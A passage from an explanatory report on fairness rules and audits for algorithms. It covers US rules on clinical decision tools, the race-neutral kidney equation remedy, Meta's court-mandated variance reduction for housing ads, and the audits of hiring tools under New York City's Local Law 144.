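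The recommendations are voluntary, so their effect depends on journals, regulators and buyers. Staff of the UK medicines regulator, the World Health Organization and *The Lancet Digital Health* co-wrote the paper. The European Association of Science Editors (EASE) has also encouraged its members to take an interest. EASE's *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2025) describes the recommendations as useful to editors who handle relevant manuscripts, but this is a weaker measure than rejecting papers that ignore them.

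### US rules on clinical decision tools

American hospitals have a legal duty to look for bias. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services finalised a rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. According to the National Law Review, the rule covers health care providers and others that receive federal funds, the department itself and the health insurance exchanges. They must not discriminate by race, sex, age, disability or national origin through "patient care decision support tools". These tools include formulas and equations as well as algorithms, according to the law firm Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*.

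The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on 8 February 2026, under the title *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. Besides the general ban on discrimination, it places a continuing duty on organisations to make reasonable efforts both to identify tools with input variables that measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they find. The rule does not prescribe a fairness metric.

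The duty to search is poorly suited to the 2019 case, because it covers a tool's inputs and the bias came from what the tool predicted. A hospital would have had to list the care management algorithm because it used age and sex. But a hospital looking for tools with race as an input would have had no reason to suspect this one of racial bias. The general ban still applies to such a tool, though a hospital could hardly know it was breaking the ban without an audit like Obermeyer's. The *Playbook* even argues that race can be a useful input if the model has the right target, since it may help the model predict need more accurately.

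Responsibility falls on the organisation that uses the tool. Some commenters on the draft rule wanted developers to share the liability, but the department declined, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. A hospital can stop using a biased product or press the seller to change it, but usually can't retrain it. The rule may therefore influence developers mainly through what hospitals are willing to buy.

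Advocates welcomed the rule but saw gaps. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* points out that many tools used in health care fall outside the rule's definition, and that much will depend on what effort regulators consider "reasonable". The department asked for comments on whether to extend the rule to tools that do not directly affect patient care.

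### The kidney equation, where someone counted the outcomes

For many years, doctors in the United States estimated kidney function with an equation that included race. The equation is a fixed formula, not a learned model, but its correction is much better documented than most changes to AI systems. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for transplant waiting lists nationwide, so it could order every hospital to make the change. A national registry also records who gets a kidney.

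The equation estimates glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) based on how well the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. Older versions raised the result for Black patients by about 16–18%, according to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*. The adjustment came from 1990s studies that found higher creatinine in Black participants and attributed it to muscle mass.

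A candidate can start to gain waiting time, which counts heavily towards priority for a kidney, when eGFR falls to 20 or below. If a Black patient's result was 18 without the adjustment, adding 16% would have made it 20.9, so the patient would have had to become sicker before starting to gain waiting time.

In 2021 two American kidney organisations recommended a kidney function equation that does not use race. According to *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), the OPTN banned race-based equations for its purposes on 27 July 2022. On 5 January 2023 it ordered transplant programmes to search their waiting lists within a year for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral equation, and to apply for the lost waiting time on their behalf.

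By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit, with a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total. These figures come from a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, which HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) summarises. The researchers compared transplant rates among 181,314 candidates before and after the policy:

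| Candidates | Change when the policy began, per 1,000 listings | Trend afterwards, per 1,000 listings per month |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 5.3 more transplants | −0.10 |
| All others | 0.6 more (not statistically significant) | −0.10 |

*An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that 7,484 of the people who received credit had a transplant during the study. Many of them would have received a kidney without the policy. Better evidence of its effect is that the transplant rate for Black candidates jumped while the rate for others hardly changed. The slow decline afterwards was the same in both groups, so it probably has little to do with the policy, and a one-time credit for lost waiting time would be expected to produce only a single rise anyway.

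This is still not a randomised trial, so another event in early 2023 that affected only Black candidates could have produced the same pattern. Hospitals also submitted the credits over many months, which makes it harder to separate the periods before and after the policy. But *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a separate analysis that followed 166,099 adults for 14 months on either side of the policy, reached a similar result. Transplants from deceased donors became significantly more common among Black candidates, but not among other candidates with similar characteristics and time on the list.

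Lyden and colleagues found no apparent difference between Black and other candidates in the trend of deaths on the waiting list. This result doesn't rule out a health benefit from the policy, because most people with credit were still waiting in March 2024 and the benefits of a transplant come largely after a patient leaves the list.

The study found a small, statistically insignificant increase in transplants for the other candidates, although moving some people up the list might be expected to hurt others when kidneys are scarce. If the number of transplants had been fixed, the Black candidates' gain would have meant roughly 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for everyone else, given the sizes of the two groups. The total number of transplants was growing, which may have offset this loss, but the result can't rule out a small one.

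The correction also missed people. Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer he was surprised that fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit. (The totals above suggest a share closer to 37%, so the two figures probably count candidates differently.) Some of those missed had no earlier test result to correct because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Others may have been listed at hospitals with too few staff to search old records.

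*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* identified 274 Black patients at one transplant centre who were eligible for credit. Of these, 109 received it and 104 did not because they lacked the necessary laboratory results. Of the rest, 26 already had a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and nine had died.

In June 2025 the OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee asked the network's board to tighten the policy. Under its proposal, hospitals would have to write down which records they search and tell every candidate whether they found evidence to support a claim for lost time.

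## Advertising audits and a fairness metric set by court settlement, 2019 to 2026

The US rule on clinical decision tools requires hospitals to look for bias but names no fairness metric. Meta, which owns Facebook, agreed to a specific metric in 2022 to settle a US government lawsuit over housing ads. It had to keep the metric within numeric limits by fixed dates, and an outside reviewer would check the figures. Meta met the targets, but researchers later found that the system it built to meet them also made ads reach fewer people and cost more.

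### How a neutral ad reaches a skewed audience

Advertisers on Facebook choose who is eligible to see an ad (targeting), and Facebook decides which of those people see it (delivery). To fill each ad slot, Facebook runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person, weighing each advertiser's bid and the ad's predicted relevance to them. In 2016 ProPublica showed that housing advertisers could exclude people by "ethnic affinity". Facebook later restricted such options, but these changes affected only targeting.

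In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested how Facebook delivers ads by buying more than $8,500 of them as ordinary customers. The ads in each comparison ran at the same time with the same audience and bidding strategy, so competition from other advertisers affected them equally. Facebook reports viewers' sex but not their race, so the team used North Carolina voter records, which list race, to build audiences in which Black and white voters lived in different areas. They then inferred viewers' race from their location.

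The team advertised 11 kinds of job, using five different pictures for each. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Women made up 85% of the audience for supermarket cashier jobs, and Black users made up 75% of the audience for taxi jobs. The audiences for housing ads differed by race but hardly by sex. An estimated 49% of those who saw an ad for cheap houses were white, compared with 27% for luxury rentals.

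Facebook's software seems to have made these choices before any users had responded. Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. The "male" squares still reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% for the "female" ones, much the same as when the pictures were visible. Budget also affected who saw an ad. The audience for the same ad was over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% on a high one, probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women.

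The team ran these ads itself, so the figures do not show how skewed housing and job ads are in general. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had already filed a complaint against Facebook in August 2018 and charged it in March 2019, shortly before the paper appeared, so the audit did not start the government's case. But Facebook had replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated, and the audit provided evidence that it did.

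### Separating skew from differences in qualification

US employment law lets advertisers prefer people with the qualifications a job needs, so a skewed audience is not necessarily discriminatory. Facebook could still argue, for example, that more men than women are qualified to fell trees. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) addressed this objection by pairing jobs that need the same qualifications but attract different proportions of men and women.

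For example, Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers. Men make up 98% of the drivers at Domino's, while women make up more than half at Instacart. If Facebook considered only qualifications, the two ads should reach the same proportion of women. The researchers ran both at once, to the same audience, and tested the difference with this formula:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

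Here s₁ and s₂ are the proportions of women among those who saw each ad, s is the proportion for both ads together, and n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes. A Z above 1.96 counts as significant. If 1,000 people saw each ad, and women made up 50% of Instacart's viewers and 40% of Domino's, Z would be about 4.5.

On Facebook, the Domino's ad went to a significantly higher proportion of men, matching the existing workforce. The same ads showed no significant skew on LinkedIn, though with 340 impressions per ad, the study's minimum, the test would miss a gap of less than about seven points. The result still suggests that online job ads can be delivered without a large skew.

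The method relies on the assumption that the two jobs require the same qualifications. It also cannot test equal opportunity directly, since outsiders do not know which users are qualified.

### What the settlement measures

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and settled the same month. In the *Settlement Agreement* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a $115,054 penalty and build a Variance Reduction System for housing ads. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences, a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Meta had introduced Special Ad Audiences after an earlier settlement in 2019, to replace a tool that had raised discrimination concerns. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an outside audit found Special Ad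 Audiences was still biased.

The new system compares two audiences for each ad. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the eligible people who have seen this particular ad. An impression is a single display of an ad, and the comparison uses impressions instead of people:

- The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in the past 30 days.
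- The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this ad.

Weighting people by their recent impressions allows for the fact that some groups spend more time on the platform. The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios:

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

This is not the variance of ordinary statistics. It is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another to make the two audiences match. Consider an ad with these ratios:

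| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Delivery ratio | 12% | 18% | 60% | 10% |
| Difference | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The differences add up to 20 points, and the variance is half that, or 10%. This means 10% of the ad's impressions went to white users instead of Black and Hispanic users.

Meta's engineers explain the reasoning behind the metric in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They consider the metric close to demographic parity, or to equal opportunity if everyone the advertiser targets counts as qualified.

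Because the metric uses absolute differences, it permits large relative disparities for small groups, much as the Fairness Discrepancy Rate did for rare false matches. If Black users had an eligible ratio of 13% and a delivery ratio of 3%, the variance could be 10%, which is within the looser of the settlement's two limits. Relative to their eligible ratios, Black users would get about a fifth as many impressions as everyone else, so the ad would fall far short of the four-fifths rule.

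### How Meta estimates race and adjusts delivery

Meta records the sex that users report in their profiles but not their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census data on surnames with data on who lives in each ZIP code. Meta counts impressions in batches and adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them. The noise makes the measured variance less precise, especially for ads with few impressions.

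Timmaraju and colleagues explain how the system uses these measurements:

1. While an ad is running, the system repeatedly estimates which groups are getting too few impressions.
2. When the ad could next appear to someone, two trained models, one for sex and one for race, receive this information and a numerical summary of the person's behaviour on Meta's platforms. They do not receive the person's sex or race.
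3. Each model votes on whether to raise the bid. The bid rises only if both agree.
4. The system multiplies the advertiser's bid by a fixed number, adds the ad's quality score and lets the auction proceed. A raised bid would have put the ad first in about 40% of past auctions.

The models learned from simulated auctions, in which they were rewarded when extra impressions went to an underserved group. They can therefore work only by learning patterns in behaviour that partly reveal people's sex and race, and the same kind of pattern can cause bias.

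Meta also tried a version that lowers the bid whenever the models do not vote to raise it. In a two-week test, raising bids alone cut the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% by 54% for sex and 30% for race. Also lowering bids increased these reductions to 76% and 54%. But a lower bid improves the metric by keeping the ad away from people in the overserved group, which helps people in the underserved group only if they get those impressions instead.

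### The targets and the reviewer's findings

In January 2023, the parties agreed on targets for the minimum share of housing ads with a variance within 10% or 5%. These minimums rose in three stages over the year. The table combines the targets, from a U.S. Department of Justice letter to the court (2023), with Meta's results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

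| Ads and maximum variance | By April 2023 | By August 2023 | By December 2023 | Result, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Over 1,000 impressions** | | | | |
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| **At least 300 impressions** | | | | |
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
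| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race, 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta beat every target, but about one in seven of the larger ads still had a racial variance above 10%. If the system's reductions in Meta's two-week test also held in normal use, then without it roughly a quarter of housing ads would have had a variance above 10% for sex, and a third for race.

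Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, was the independent reviewer. It recalculated the variance of every ad from totals that Meta supplied, and its results matched Meta's exactly. It also tested the method on artificial data. The results for race were sensitive to the 50% probability cut-off that Meta uses to estimate race, but Guidehouse considered the cut-off reasonable because it is standard practice. Guidehouse had verified compliance in its earlier reports too.

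These reviews are good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but weaker evidence that the totals were right. Imana, Shen and colleagues point out that Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no test ads and received no information about costs.

### What happened to reach and cost

The 2025 study by Imana and colleagues was the first independent test of the system on live ads. The researchers ran pairs of identical ads and labelled one in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. None of the ads was really about housing, because running a real housing ad without the label would have broken Meta's rules. Across 36 paired tests, the ads promoted a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each ad ran for a day with a budget of $20.

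The system reduced variance. In all 18 tests of race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Sex was a less demanding test, since the variance was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 cases. However, the researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the system on. This partly assumes that the system works. Even so, the system brought very different ads to a similar racial mix, which would be hard to explain if it had no effect.

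The labelled ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of the six tests of the hair product ad, which Facebook tended to show to Black women, the system showed the ad to fewer people in both of the groups compared. This is called levelling down, because the gap narrows without either group gaining.

The settlement does not prevent levelling down, because its targets cover the proportions in the audience but not the audience's size. The targets also count impressions instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero.

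Another weakness is that every ad above the minimum size counts equally towards the targets, so Meta could meet them with its many small ads and leave the large ones unchanged. The targets allow 19% of ads to exceed the 10% limit for race. Among the 32,867 political ads that Imana and colleagues examined, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. This calculation was hypothetical, and they did not show that Meta had met the targets this way.

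Meta voluntarily extended the system to US job and credit ads in October 2023 (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*), but the settlement's targets did not apply to them. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as housing, Black users made up 43–44% of its audience, compared with 55–60% under a job or credit label and 60–65% without the system. This comparison used only one product and three repetitions, so it is weak evidence about job ads in general, but it suggests that Meta enforced the metric more strictly where it was legally required to.

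A simpler method did better than Meta's system in the same study. The researchers divided the $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in every group at a lower cost. But equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, and few advertisers know the race of the people they want to reach. Meta could split the budget using its own estimates of users' race, but it would then be deliberately targeting people by race, which the settlement bars housing advertisers from doing.

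Writing for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) draws on the same research in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* to argue for minimum standards based on the number of people an ad reaches. Ebadolahi also objects that the system checks sex and race separately. If half the eligible audience were women and half were Black, an ad that reached only Black men and white women in equal numbers would have no variance on either measure, although no Black woman had seen it. Checking combinations of the groups, as *Gender Shades* did for face analysis, would expose this gap.

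None of these evaluations counted how many people found a home, a job or a loan because of the change. The best available evidence on outcomes covers who saw the ads, and it shows that the proportions improved but fewer people saw them.

### The end of court oversight in June 2026

The settlement and its requirements were due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended the settlement, Meta has since been free to weaken the system or switch it off. It is unclear whether Meta has done either, or whether it still measures variance.

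Public reporting appears to have declined well before then. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025) lists five reviewer's reports, the latest from October 2024. As of January 2026, the page had not been updated since January 2025. Meta had to provide a report every four months throughout the term, so later ones may exist elsewhere.

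Past compliance does not reliably show how the system performs now, because advertisers, users and Meta's software keep changing. Even an unchanged algorithm can become more or less fair as its market changes, as Liu (2026) found for property valuations in *Fairness Drift*.

### The Dutch and French rulings on job ads

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's delivery of job ads was discriminatory. France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion in October. Both decisions followed tests in which the campaign group Global Witness placed job ads without targeting either sex. Napolitano reports that women made up 93% of the French audience for preschool teacher jobs and 6% of the audience for mechanic jobs.

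Meta rejected the French ruling, arguing that its algorithms try to show ads to the people most interested in them, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. The comparison has some force for sports goods, but Ali and colleagues had already identified an important difference for jobs in 2019. Anyone can buy a sports magazine to see its ads, but a woman on Facebook cannot easily find out which mechanic jobs she is not being shown. Employers also cannot count on Facebook to reach both sexes when they want to.

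The Global Witness figures resemble the 2019 results more than the 2021 ones. Teachers and mechanics need different qualifications, and the figures do not show how much of the gap Meta could attribute to that difference. The Domino's and Instacart comparison controls for qualifications better, but it was done in the United States.

There is no sign that Meta has extended the US remedy to Europe. Its announcements up to December 2023 mention the Variance Reduction System only for the United States and Canada. For Europe, they mention only limits on targeting in certain countries, which would not have prevented the skew that Global Witness found. The method for estimating race would be hard to transfer because it depends on US census data. But the European rulings concern sex, which users report themselves, so the part of the system that handles sex could work without that data. To make much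 difference, though, Meta would probably have to apply it more strictly than it seems to have done for American job ads.

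## New York City's required audits of hiring tools, 2021 to 2026

New York City's Local Law 144 requires many employers to publish impact ratios for their hiring software every year. It sets no limits on those ratios, whereas the settlement with Meta set numeric limits on a fairness metric for one company. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. Few employers have published an audit, and there is no documented case of a published result leading to a change in a tool or in the metric.

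### What the law covers

The City Council passed the law in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) held two rounds of public comment on the detailed rules and began enforcement on 5 July 2023.

The law and final rule in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) apply to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rule, it does so if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same product, and only one would need an audit if the other said it gave interviews just as much weight.

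The audit requirement applies only to jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time and to remote jobs tied to a city office. Software that only searches a CV database or invites people to apply is exempt, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions. Employers and employment agencies, not the vendor that built the tool, are responsible for the audit.

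Anyone can be the auditor if they did not help to develop, distribute or use the tool and have no job with, or financial interest in, the employer or vendor. The city does not approve auditors. The employer must post these details on its website:

- the date of the latest audit, which must be less than a year old, and the date the employer began using the tool
- the source of the data
- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each group
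- the number of people whose sex or race is unknown

Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation.

The law requires no action if the results are bad. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so an employer that publishes a low ratio may give evidence to people who want to sue it.

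### The required calculations

If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. These rows come from the city's own made-up example:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
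| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Native American women are the only group in the full example with a ratio below 0.8. But only 17 of them applied, so selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. They also make up less than 1% of applicants, and the rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group below 2%.

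Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group who scored above it. The impact ratio compares these rates. The city's second example is a tool that scores "culture fit":

| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
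| Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic | 28 | 64.2% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 24 | 41.7% | 0.65 |
| Hispanic men | 16 | 75.0% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25.0% | 0.33 |

The gap between men and women looks modest until the auditor combines sex with race, as the *Gender Shades* audit did for face analysis.

The median is a poor guide if the employer selects far fewer than half of the candidates. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, list such mismatches between the metric and the way employers use the tools among the main weaknesses of the law's audits.

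### How pooled data can hide a gap

An employer may rely on an audit that combines data from several employers, as long as it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. DCWP adds that the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position. Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs:

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
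|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled audit shows perfect equality, although the tool favours Black applicants for the warehouse job and white applicants for the finance job. Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. If the tool selects 60% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, and Black applicants mostly apply for the second while white applicants mostly apply for the first, Black applicants will have a lower pooled selection rate even though the tool selects both groups at the same rate for each job.

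### The four-fifths guideline

The city drew its metric from federal employment guidelines, not from audits of AI. The rule describes its calculations as consistent with the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under those guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". New York adopted the ratio but not the four-fifths threshold.

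Watkins and colleagues objected in 2022 that technical work on fairness often treats the guideline as the legal test of discrimination, which it is not. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, calls it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick and colleagues point out. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation, but the employer's conduct may still be lawful. That can depend on whether the tool serves a real business need and whether a less discriminatory method would serve it as well, neither of which a ratio measures.

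A tool can also pass the four-fifths test while doing considerable harm. If it selects 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, but it selects 900 fewer women than men, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The EEOC's guidance therefore also considers statistical significance, which the city's rule does not require auditors to report.

Still, there is a good case for a common measure as simple as the impact ratio, which requires only the tool's decisions and can be compared across vendors and years. Researchers have used it to study a US hiring vendor and a Spanish public agency, although Spanish law has no equivalent threshold. The ratio works well for deciding where to look more closely, but it is misused when an employer presents a result above 0.8 as proof that its tool is fair.

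### How many employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues tested compliance from a job seeker's point of view. They drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates or offered many internships. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings for up to 30 minutes per employer.

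| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such openings | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The 18 with audit reports made up 5% of the sample. Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so the 5% is not a compliance rate, though people sometimes quote it as one. If the students found no audit, the employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, might have put the report where they couldn't find it, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company published an audit with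 a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

Nearly all the published results were good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and never posted it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool in the city. Employers have a clear motive to hide bad results, because a discrimination case could cost much more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. The published audits are therefore probably not typical.

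Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, published by early November 2024. These included audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They also found that many tools could have impact ratios below four-fifths after accounting for applicants whose race or sex data is missing.

The city's first example excludes 250 people of unknown sex or race. If only 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall to 41.3% and the impact ratio would drop from 0.84 to just under 0.80, provided the rate for white applicants stayed the same. Auditors can't estimate the missing data, as Meta does for its housing ads, because DCWP forbids inferred race or sex in these audits. An employer with too little data may use "test data" instead, but the city has set no standards for it.

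Auditors have also complained about the law's requirements. Eticas, a company that built software to automate the audits, reported problems with the data, the groups covered and the ratios (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*).

### The state's review and the city's response

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

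DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers posted the results. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that DCWP had taken the 32 names from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The city therefore did not check companies that had published nothing.

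DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better, review audits more carefully and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to look for violations nobody had complained about, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate fully the problems the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter because applicants rejected by a tool will rarely know that it was used, let alone whether it needed an audit.

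Enforcement may have become stricter in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Law firms sell such advice, so they have a reason to stress the risk. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

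It is unclear whether the city changed the audit rule itself in 2026. DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, shows no amended rule, and the proposed rules that WilmerHale lists concern hidden fees and customer service chatbots. Better enforcement of the existing rule would produce more audits, but those audits could still pool different jobs.

### A study of 4 million job applications

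The best evidence on pooling comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study of records from pymetrics. The company screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each position, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored 0.5 or more, and the employer was likely to reject the rest without further review.

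The data covered 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. With all positions pooled, the tool recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate was 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold.

The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

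| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana compares the pattern to a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so the average looks balanced.

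To prevent this, the company had aimed to remove bias from every model before use. Outside researchers it funded had confirmed that seven of its models were built to avoid adverse impact, but those checks did not guarantee similar results among later applicants.

The records predate enforcement of Local Law 144, so the study did not test an audit made under it. The pooled ratios match an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers. The study shows that the kind of pooling the city allows can hide large gaps, but its results may not apply to tools that read CVs. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job and did not know whom employers hired. About 60% of applicants had not reported their race, so the true number of positions with adverse impact is probably higher.

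Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, as US employment guidelines already do, and note that the city's worked example seems to pool all positions. However, many positions have too few applicants to test. Even with 4 million applications, the team could test fewer than half of the positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. An auditor could publish both the ratio for each position and the pooled ratio, using the pooled one where a position has too little data.

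The team also found that, among people who applied to ten positions, the tool rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected by chance. Some employers shared the same model, so an applicant rejected by one would automatically be rejected by the others. Impact ratios would not reveal this problem, because it can shut out individuals even if every group has the same selection rate.

### An audit of a whole hiring process

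New York's audits examine the tool, but people also influence who gets a job. In August 2026, *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reported an audit of the full process at Barcelona Activa, the city of Barcelona's employment agency. An employer sends the agency a vacancy. A staff member turns it into search terms, runs them on the commercial platform TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and sends the employer a shortlist.

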